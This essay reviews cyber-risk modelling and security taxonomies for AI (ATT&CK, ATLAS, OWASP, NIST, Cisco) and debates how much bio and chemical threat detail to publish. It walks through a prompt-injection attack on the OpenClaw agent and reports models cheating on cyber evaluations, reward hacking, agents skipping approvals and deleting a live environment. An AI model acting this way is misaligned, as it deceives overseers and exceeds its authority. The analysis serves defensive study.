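*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, comes closer to estimating risk. It starts with scenarios, uses ATT&CK to choose the tactics and techniques relevant to each, and gathers data on the risk without AI. It then estimates how the risk changes with a model's scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

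The estimates come from a Delphi process, in which experts give their own figures, then revise them after seeing the group's answers. SaferAI ran one version with human experts and another with language models. The figures go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probability of each depends on the quantities linked to it. A computer draws many random values from the network to produce a range of outcomes. Unlike simple multiplication, such a network can represent a defence that affects several steps at once.

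Here is a much simpler calculation of the same general kind, with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $120 million |

The expected damage rises sixfold, although no single factor more than doubles. ATT&CK would help only with the third row, by showing which steps an attempt must include.

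SaferAI's results include the proportional increase in expected harm and the ATT&CK tactics that benefit most from AI. A defender could use the tactics directly. Expected harm doesn't distinguish a rare, huge loss from a certain, smaller one, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $10 million. Anyone concerned with catastrophe should therefore also look at the worst simulated outcomes and check that the scenarios allow for catastrophic ones.

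The least reliable step is probably the one from a test score to a real attack. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench can show how often a criminal would succeed against a particular hospital, so the experts have to judge it. Language models can produce these judgements cheaply, but several models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is poor evidence. The judgements in the network are still guesses rather than measurements, but the network makes them explicit and lets other people change them, which is an advantage over an unexplained "high" or "low".

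Work in 2026 has mostly tried to measure ability better. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends a scoring system for single hacking tasks to complete operations. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders, which would address a major gap in AISI's ranges. Better measurements would improve the estimate for one row of the table above, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

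### Why full coverage can mislead

Companies often show their ATT&CK coverage as a grid with the covered techniques in green. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) explains why two companies with the same green square can have very different protection. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, by editing the registry, with a command-line program or from an XML file. Feffer calls these "implementations" of one technique. If a company's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, its implementation coverage is 2/8, although the square is green.

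The rules can also differ in quality. A robust rule is hard for an attacker to avoid, unlike one that looks for a particular filename. A precise rule rarely reacts to innocent activity. Suppose a rule catches 90% of attacks and wrongly reacts to one innocent event in 1,000. On a network with a million innocent events a day, it produces 1,000 false alarms, and an analyst may well overlook a real attack among them.

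The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision in its Volt Typhoon study. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and its partner agencies attribute the group to the Chinese state. Volt Typhoon is known for "living off the land", which means using tools already on the victim's computers. That makes it a demanding test for detection rules, which can also flag legitimate use of those tools, as an alarm on every use of ipconfig would.

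Suppose an intruder needs ten techniques and a company has a green square for each, so its technique coverage is 100%, but it detects only two of the eight implementations of each technique. An intruder who chose implementations at random would have a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of avoiding detection at every step. With the same coverage, an intruder who knows which implementations common products detect could choose the others every time and avoid detection entirely.

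The same problem affects an AI developer that claims to have tested its model on every technique in a list. ATT&CK's Enterprise domain has 227 techniques, so if each had, say, eight implementations, a complete test would need 1,816 separate tasks, not counting sub-techniques or sequences of techniques. If the model fails one task for a technique, that shows only that it failed at that implementation within the test's budget.

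Successes also need checking, because a model may pass a task without having the ability the task was meant to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. What a model can do also depends on where it starts. RAND observed one model using progress that another model had made on the same target. A model that can't break into a network from outside might still do great damage once someone else has broken in.

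A regulator could learn much more from the claim if the developer also reported which implementations it tried, how many attempts and tokens it allowed, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone was defending the target. The developer should also let the model attempt whole attacks without a prescribed route. If the model failed all of them, the regulator still wouldn't have a figure for the probability of a catastrophe, but a success would show that the developer couldn't rely on the model's failures at individual techniques to rule out a whole attack.

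## Do different people and vocabularies label the same attack alike?

A regulator can compare two companies' reports only if both use the same label for the same thing. This is fairly easy with broad labels, since almost anyone would file a hacked power station under "cyber offence". A defender learns much more from a label chosen from ATT&CK's 227 techniques, but several of them may fit the same action.

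Every new category can overlap with the existing ones. A list of *n* categories has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that someone could confuse. That is 6 pairs for the four risks in the EU's Code, 45 for OWASP's ten entries and 25,651 for ATT&CK's 227 techniques. Nobody would confuse most of these pairs, but confusing a small share is enough to produce conflicting labels. Disagreements also add up over an attack with several steps. If two analysts agree on each step 90% of the time, independently, they will give a four-step attack identical labels only 66% of the time.

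### Three products, one command

Virkud and colleagues compared how the makers of three commercial security products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, had applied ATT&CK by October 2022. The makers tag each product's rules for detecting suspicious activity with ATT&CK techniques. At least two products had dedicated rules for 37 threats, such as a particular piece of malware or hacking group. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique. The techniques matched fully for one threat. Altogether, the products agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%.

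These figures probably overstate the disagreement about labels, because malware does many things and two companies may have written rules for different behaviors. Individual cases are better evidence. For example, one command associated with the hacking tool Meterpreter would set off a rule in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black label it Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk labels it Command and Scripting Interpreter and Create or Modify System Process. Both choices are sensible, since the intruder uses the command line to borrow another user's access.

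In another case, Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files the behaviour under Command and Control, and Splunk files it under Exfiltration. The company's choice of product would therefore determine whether an analyst concluded that the intruder was taking control of the machine or stealing data.

A member of MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that this diversity in labeling could be positive. That may be true for an analyst trying to understand one alert. But the diversity is a problem for anyone who pools incidents from many companies, because the totals for each technique would partly reflect which vendors' software those companies use.

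The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied what it calls ambiguous techniques, which are behaviours, such as running ipconfig, that can be either an attack or ordinary work. Its latest research sets minimum requirements for the logs a defender needs and scores how much confidence those logs justify. This helps an analyst decide whether an event is an attack, but not which of two overlapping labels to give it.

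### Agreement on broader categories

People seem to agree much better on OWASP's ten entries. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, had two researchers independently label 100 security advisories with the 2025 list. Their agreement was 0.76 by one statistic, Cohen's kappa, and 0.95 by another, Gwet's AC1. In both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce:

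(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 estimate chance agreement differently, which matters for rare categories. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 advisories as prompt injection, with 6 in common. They agree on 92 advisories, including the 86 that neither marked. Chance agreement is 82% under kappa, which gives a score of 0.56, and 18% under AC1, which gives 0.90. But they agreed on only 6 of the 14 advisories that either of them marked. Kappa is the more cautious measure for a rare category like this one, and most categories in a catastrophic-risk taxonomy would be rare.

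Experts can agree almost perfectly on still broader categories. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), two raters sorted attacks on websites into six classes with a kappa of 1.00, and a fourth expert's check gave 0.94. Nobody labelled the finer techniques a second time, so the study doesn't measure how much agreement drops with more detailed labels. On a more subjective score, calibrating their judgements raised the kappa between pairs of experts from between 0.22 and 0.41 to at least 0.93. The gain may not carry over fully to new material. In a validation set, agreement after calibration was 0.72 to 0.74 by a different statistic, and 0.59 when a fourth expert checked the scores.

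Language models had more uneven results. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, describe how three models sorted the 6,639 incident records behind the OWASP ranking. Each model chose one of 20 candidate entries for a record or marked it as out of scope. People then checked samples. When the models chose Prompt Injection or Supply Chain they were right 93% of the time, compared with 31% for Hidden Context Exposure and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. (Lambros and Wilson also say that about 29 people took part in the expert survey, far fewer than the "hundreds" in other accounts of the vote.)

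Many of the errors come from real overlaps. An attacker may extract a model's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so the incident belongs under both headings. A political deepfake fits three separate candidate entries, which covered misleading content, weaponised uses of AI and attacks through video. Human reviewers also struggled to separate those three. Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents from OWASP's project on agents and reproduced only 26% of the label assignments.

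Allowing more than one label removes some of these forced choices. Shifat and colleagues allowed several, and 37 of their 100 advisories needed them. Prompt injection appeared in 18. At least 13 of those were also labeled Excessive Agency or Improper Output Handling, so a single label would have left something out. This makes it more plausible that OWASP's incident count missed some prompt injections because OWASP filed them under another part of the attack.

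### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify an attack by five things:

- **System:** whether the target is predictive or generative AI.
- **Life-cycle stage:** whether the attack happens in training, for example, or after release.
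- **Goal:** which property of the system the attacker wants to violate, such as its availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data.
- **Capabilities:** what the attacker can control, such as part of the training data.
- **Knowledge:** how much the attacker knows about the model and how it learned.

Someone who slips mislabelled photographs into an image classifier's training data is attacking the integrity of predictive AI at the training stage. The attacker controls some of the data and may know nothing about the model's internals. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures without an attacker, so their taxonomy doesn't cover the coding agent that deleted Amazon's live environment.

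The 2025 edition added a numbered index of attacks. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev lists precise references and software that checks compliance among the reasons for adding it. The index groups attacks by the attacker's goal, and many attacks serve several goals. Prompt Injection (NISTAML.018) has the same number under all four goals where it appears, but Model Poisoning has three numbers, so searching a database for one will miss the cases filed under the other two.

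On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. The public could comment until 18 December, so the agent entries may still change.

### One attack in three vocabularies

The table classifies HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, in which a web page took control of the agent. The classification is unofficial, and another analyst could defend different labels in several rows.

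| Step | ATLAS | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | NIST, 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys instructions hidden on a web page | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | One-to-one, though OWASP's entry is broader |
| The model calls a tool that runs commands without restriction | Invoking the agent's tools; Command and Scripting Interpreter | Excessive Agency | Compromising Connected Resources | Two ATLAS techniques to one entry |
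| A script adds the attacker's text to future system prompts | Modify AI Agent Configuration | No close entry | No separate entry | Missing from two |
| The attacker sends new orders from a remote server | Command and Control (a tactic) | No close entry | No separate entry | Missing from two |

The vocabularies match best on the step most specific to language models. OWASP's separate list for agents would fill one gap with its entry for Memory and Context Poisoning. The one-click attack on OpenClaw would leave more gaps, because steps such as Malicious Link and Escape to Host are ordinary hacking. ATLAS includes such steps, but the other two vocabularies mostly leave them to conventional security.

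A crosswalk is a published table of such matches. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, matches 11 types of attack to NIST's index and to ATLAS. It also connects ATLAS's prompt injection technique with NIST's Indirect Prompt Injection. But it puts Compromising Connected Resources under prompt injection too, labeling the attack by how it began. The table above puts it beside the use of tools, which came later in the attack.

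Their crosswalk has all three kinds of match. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, has one entry in each vocabulary. Data poisoning has five entries in NIST's index. Adversarial fine-tuning has no entry in either vocabulary, and code injection is in ATLAS but not in NIST's index.

Many-to-one matches make a crosswalk unreliable for automatic translation. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their prompt injection category to four ATLAS techniques and six NIST entries. A program that used this category to convert ATLAS labels into NIST labels would produce 24 possible pairs. One pair would wrongly treat the theft of a system prompt and a leak of information from users' conversations as the same attack. Kiribuchi and colleagues wrote their guide for people, who can see this error.

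Knowing the weakness in the code doesn't tell an analyst which OWASP risk applies, either. Shifat and colleagues found the same CWE weakness, command injection, in advisories they had labelled Excessive Agency, Prompt Injection, Supply Chain and Improper Output Handling.

### Coverage of attacks on groups of agents

People can't agree on a label for an attack if their vocabulary doesn't have one. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale for how they treat each of 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's project on agents scored highest, at 65.3%, and five threats were not covered by any framework.

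Nguyen and colleagues also say that no framework achieves majority coverage of any of their nine categories, which seems inconsistent with 65.3% overall. A possible explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. In that case, 65.3% would mean an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that they treat as the minimum acceptable score, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

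The way the threats were chosen also affects the result. Generative AI proposed about 1,700 candidates, and one certified specialist did the first review. The instructions required each threat to differ from those in NIST's publications, including its 2025 taxonomy. This is reasonable for finding gaps, but it puts NIST at a disadvantage in the comparison. The study provides better evidence that threats to groups of agents need more work than it does for ranking the frameworks.

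### Cisco's long definitions

Cisco puts security and safety in one taxonomy. Chang and colleagues define security as protecting AI systems and keeping people accountable for them, and safety as helping ensure the systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values.

Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the second version, released nine months after the first. The first version treated prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate objectives, but Cisco's staff found that researchers disagreed on how to classify the hardest cases. The second version puts both under Goal Hijacking and keeps distinctions such as the source of the input at lower levels, so analysts who disagree on the exact technique can still agree on the objective.

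The second version also adds an objective for agents that go wrong without an outside instruction, called Agentic Autonomy Failures. It has three techniques:

- **Excessive Agency:** the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval.
- **Goal Drift:** the agent replaces its assigned goal with another or gradually abandons its limits.
- **Reward Hacking:** the agent makes its work look successful, for example by gaming a metric.

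Cisco classifies the Hugging Face incident as Reward Hacking combined with Excessive Agency. This classification captures the agents' focus on the scorer, which a list of ATT&CK techniques would omit.

For borderline cases, Cisco's staff write a long specification for each category, which they call a constitution. It defines the category's scope, explains how the category differs from similar ones, and gives examples of what does and doesn't belong. If an agent deletes a database without permission and then restores it completely, the restoration may remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the agent still exceeded its authority. If a user had to stop the agent, that doesn't count as the agent correcting itself.

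Cisco argues that no person can keep so much detail in mind, whereas an advanced model can apply the whole text to every case. A model may well apply the rules more consistently than a person, but that includes any bad rules. Cisco's announcement gives no figures for agreement before and after the change. A simple test would have several people and several models label the same 100 incidents, first with short definitions and then with the constitutions.

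Some labels will remain hard to tell apart however long their definitions are. Cisco distinguishes Goal Drift from Goal Hijacking by whether anyone can identify an outside instruction. If the logs are incomplete, an agent redirected by a poisoned document will look like one that drifted by itself. The two labels belong to different objectives, so comparing labels by objective doesn't remove the disagreement.

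Cisco's framework shows that one taxonomy can cover both attacks and unprompted failures, with broad categories divided into finer ones. This partly supports the proposal to link broad catastrophic risks to techniques. Cisco's broad categories group similar behaviours, so it is fairly easy to place a technique under one of them. But "loss of control" is an outcome that many different behaviours might contribute to, and someone would still have to work out how they lead to it.

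### When the labels change

A label can also change meaning between versions. In Cisco's first version, OB-002 meant Jailbreak. In the second it means Agentic Autonomy Failures.

An OWASP number can also refer to a different risk when the ranking changes, and even Lambros and Wilson, who lead the project, use the 2025 numbers with the 2026 names. They call Hidden Context Exposure LLM07, which is the number for Misinformation in the published 2026 list. To deal with this problem, OWASP ties its mappings between the list and nine other frameworks to particular versions. The matches stay correct for those versions, but someone has to review them whenever one of the nine frameworks changes.

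How hard it is to update old records depends on the change. In April 2026, MITRE withdrew nine techniques for industrial systems and named a replacement for each. Module Firmware, for example, became a sub-technique of Modify Firmware. A program can automatically update records that use the withdrawn labels. It can also handle a merger such as Cisco's, because each old label maps to only one new label.

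A split is harder. Since MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, an incident recorded only under the old name could belong to either. ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in July and files Modify AI Agent Configuration under it. Turning off the request for confirmation, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw, sounds like Defense Impairment, but another attacker might change the configuration to stay hidden, which would fit Stealth. An analyst has to go back to the description of the incident to choose correctly.

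A catalogue of catastrophic risks would probably need many such splits as people learned more about the threats. It would also have few cases, so its maintainers could reread them all after each revision if they had kept the full accounts as well as the labels.

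## How much detail can be published about biological and chemical threats?

Anyone can read ATT&CK and ATLAS, including the attackers whose methods they describe. People in computer security usually defend this openness on three grounds. Attackers mostly know the methods already, since MITRE takes most of them from reported attacks. A great many defenders need them, because every organisation with a network has to protect itself. And a software company can often fix a flaw soon after hearing about it. (Even here the defence isn't perfect: MITRE described the one-click attack on OpenClaw before it had mitigations for the first three steps.)

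### Do the reasons for openness carry over?

Whether attackers already know a method depends on who they are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that sharing easily discovered information does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they already have it or will soon find it. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may be unable to find even easily discovered information without help.

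Suppose, for illustration, that five governments with weapons programmes each have a 90% chance of finding a method unaided, while 1,000 unskilled people with bad intentions each have a 1% chance. If publication informs everyone, it reaches an average of 0.5 governments and 990 individuals who would not have found the method themselves. Most of those individuals still lack the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. If one in 1,000 could use it, publication would add about one capable attacker. If an AI model's advice raised that to one in 100, publication would add about ten. A published entry could therefore become more dangerous as models improve, even though its text stays the same.

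Fewer defenders need details of biological and chemical threats than need details of computer attacks. A hospital can act on ATT&CK's phishing entry but could do little with an entry on how someone might produce a pathogen. The main users of such an entry would be vaccine and drug developers, public health agencies, suppliers of biological materials and AI developers who test their models. A catalogue's maintainers could contact many of them privately. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write that, for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings almost all the benefits of sharing.

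It is hard to decide who should receive dangerous details. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. This also severely limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues use the case to show that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess.

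Fast repair is the reason that applies least well to biological and chemical threats. Developing a vaccine or drug takes much longer than writing a software patch, and health services then have to get it to everyone at risk. A flaw in an AI model is more like an ordinary software flaw, because the developer may be able to quickly block a prompt that draws out dangerous biological advice. But the developer can't do this for models that people have already downloaded. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, warn that attackers who can modify a model's weights can disable its safety training and might then use it for help with biological or chemical weapons.

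A catalogue could therefore treat attacks on a model's safeguards differently from steps towards a weapon. Its maintainers could publish many of the attacks once developers had fixed the flaws they exploit, but the steps towards a weapon might stay dangerous for decades.

Chemical weapons are a less extreme case than contagious diseases because a chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, which limits the harm from one release. The same is true of botulinum toxin. Lewis and colleagues thought that the worst case for the new type was a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, which might favour at least limited disclosure. The EU's Code lists chemical and biological threats under one heading, but that alone doesn't justify giving their entries the same level of secrecy.

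### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his types matter most for a catalogue:

- **Data hazard:** specific data create the risk, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint for a bomb.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because a capable person can work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can help.
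- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but pointing it out tells an attacker where to look.

Removing technical instructions from an entry deals with only the first of the three types. An attacker has to find a good method among countless ways to do harm. Bostrom notes that the better defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions could be to an enemy.

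Much of the information that makes ATLAS useful would create an attention hazard in a catalogue of biological threats. An attacker would learn from a maturity level of Demonstrated that a method works, and from a mitigation marked "Still Under Investigation" that nobody has a good defence yet. Even broad public warnings can draw attackers' attention to a threat. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme.

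A catalogue also brings scattered facts together. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. The piece that is hardest to find creates the greatest hazard, and any piece matters less while many others are missing. An editor who judges each entry separately could approve all of them without noticing that together they supply everything the project needs.

Secrecy has risks too. Bostrom classifies the harms of information without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire because a secret looks valuable. Secrecy can also leave well-meaning people unaware of a danger. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, critics feared the paper would help someone make smallpox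 resistant to vaccines. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise do something similar with a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

A catalogue's editors would need to decide who may see an entry before any drafts of it circulate. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that journals not publish two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, but one of the researchers had already presented his work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public row over whether to release a result draws attention to it and shows attackers which approaches experts fear most.

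### Who checks the developer's threat model?

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. An AI developer that says its model gives little help with biological weapons is making assumptions about who would use the model, which steps they would find difficult and what help they would need. If it tests the wrong steps, a reassuring score is weak evidence that the model is safe. The developer also has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

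*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed then available. One argument for publishing such reports is that outsiders can review the methods. But a reader who sees only the score and general method can't judge whether the developer tested the steps that matter.

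The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has suggested where to draw the line. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

| Who should see it | Information from an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, general method, main findings, limitations, and examples of tasks if they are safe |
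| Trusted networks, such as agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation of results |
| Only those responsible for dealing with the risk | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

These are general rules, and a dangerous result can move an item to a more restricted tier. For threats of very high magnitude, the Forum wants full threat models to stay mostly private, even within trusted networks. That is a sensible protection against misuse, but it means fewer people check the assumptions in the threat models where an error would do the most harm.

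The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. There is less to hide in that case, and outsiders have more reason to check. More disclosure would help with many evaluations, but a detailed description of the tests could still reveal which steps the developer considers critical.

Critics of secrecy are right that developers need outside checks, but a limited group can provide them if its members have enough expertise to find mistakes, access to the full threat model, and the freedom to say publicly that they disagree.

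### Six stages and no techniques

Public documents already divide biological threats more finely than the EU's Code does. The Frontier Model Forum's preliminary taxonomy of AI-bio safety evaluations has three methods: benchmarks, which are repeatable sets of questions or tasks; red-team exercises; and controlled studies, which compare people who use a model with people who use other tools. It also has four domains:

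1. Scientific knowledge
2. Scientific reasoning
3. Hazardous biological knowledge
4. Automated processes, where the model carries out steps itself

The Forum divides hazardous biological knowledge into six stages: Ideation, Design, Acquisition, Build, Release and Amplify. Like ATT&CK's tactics, each stage describes what an attacker is trying to achieve at one point in the process. The Forum explains each stage in a sentence or two but, unlike ATT&CK, lists no numbered techniques under it.

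With three methods and six stages, a developer could report results in 18 categories. A regulator could then see that one company had run a controlled study on the Build stage, while another had used only a benchmark. That is much more informative than "we tested for biological risk". But two benchmarks for the same stage could still test different things, just as a green square for an ATT&CK technique can represent very different levels of protection.

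Even the stage names aren't a common standard, since the Forum says OpenAI divided the process into a similar set of five steps. The taxonomy also leaves out chemical weapons, and its stages may not suit them. Because it classifies tests rather than attacks, it doesn't show which paths through the stages are plausible. The Forum planned to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy next, which would help show which threats the existing tests miss.

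### Public names with restricted entries

The maintainers could keep finer detail by publishing the stages and giving each restricted technique a neutral number. A developer could then report that it had tested 30 of the 40 entries under Build, and approved reviewers could look up the technique behind each number. The maintainers could change the restricted text without changing the public number, much as MITRE can add a new case to an existing entry.

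The public could compare coverage but couldn't tell whether the 10 missing entries were trivial or included the most dangerous one. If Build had 40 entries and Release had three, an attacker might also infer from the counts that people knew many more ways to complete Build than Release. To hide the counts, the maintainers could publish only the share of entries tested, rounded to the nearest 10%, but comparisons would be less exact.

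The restricted text also has to stay secret, because a leaked method can't be revoked like a stolen password. If each organisation with access independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five organisations (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 39% with 50. More reviewers will probably find more mistakes, but each is another possible source of a leak.

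### MITRE's exchange for incidents

MITRE already runs a restricted channel for AI incidents, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which it launched in autumn 2024 and modelled partly on its database for sharing aviation safety information. According to MITRE (2024), the initiative covers accidents as well as attacks. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives protected, anonymised data.

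Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024) that anonymity lets organisations report without fear for their reputations, and that the form has few required fields to make reporting easier. Both choices should bring in more reports, but the reports can be harder to check and, like OWASP's sparsest incident records, harder to classify. Colter and colleagues based the format on an existing standard for sharing cyber threat information, so members can at least combine the data with their other records.

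Sundar (2025) wrote in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* that MITRE planned to speed up incident sharing that year. The number of incidents and members in the sharing channel is unclear. When Cunningham and Dotter listed the project's results in May 2026, they counted new techniques, mitigations and case studies but gave no figures for shared incidents.

Its system of giving access in exchange for reports would also work less well for biological threats. A bank that runs many AI systems will probably have an incident to report eventually. A vaccine laboratory may never see an attempted biological attack, although it could be one of the most useful recipients of a warning. The maintainers would therefore have to admit some members for their expertise.

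### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to those models, and "capabilities of concern", which include abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for this information, all limited to safety and security, such as improving safeguards and evaluations. The Forum also built legal and technical measures to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, which matters because the members are rivals.

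Frontier Model Forum members have used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cyber security. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

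The Forum did not say how many items were shared or on what subjects, and it gave no example of a safeguard that a company changed as a result. Its members also benefit from a favourable account. It could publish counts by category, the typical delay before other members heard of a problem, and the number of safeguards changed, without revealing how to make a weapon.

Sharing is also limited to the Forum's members. A jailbreak that works on their models may also work on one from xAI, which isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. Wider membership would protect more models, but some developers might be less careful with the information, and the members might then share less.

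### Review by government institutes

A government institute could compare several companies' threat models and notice that one had left out a step the others considered important. It has less commercial interest in a favourable result than the developers, and it may have access to intelligence that they lack. This kind of review isn't new, since the Frontier Model Forum's list of published biological evaluations includes a joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024.

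In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that many developers already have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked for clearer rules on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies give to agencies. Without such rules, a company may decide it is safest to share less.

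A voluntary arrangement also lets a company withhold the threat model it is least sure of. An institute with legal powers could demand it, but the institute could make mistakes or come under political pressure to approve a model. If it published its general findings and any serious disagreement among its reviewers, outsiders would have some check on its work. For the most dangerous pathways, this seems a better compromise than sharing among developers alone, because companies that make similar assumptions may all miss the same step.

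### What a restricted catalogue loses

Restricting access to the catalogue would first hurt open contribution. Anyone can see what ATLAS contains and propose an entry. A biologist without access to a restricted catalogue could still submit an idea, but couldn't check whether it was new or find errors in existing entries. The maintainers would therefore get more duplicates and fewer corrections.

Independent checking would become slower and narrower, as it did for the botulinum toxin. Rotating the reviewers of a restricted catalogue, and having some of them write their own threat models before they see the official one, could reduce this loss. Reviewers who read the official model first might overlook the same things it does.

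The loss of a common public language would be the hardest to make up for. Researchers couldn't cite the restricted techniques, teachers couldn't explain them, and a legislator couldn't ask a company about one by name. Different groups would probably develop their own terms, and few people would have the access needed to write a crosswalk between them. Stable public names for the stages would preserve only part of the common language.
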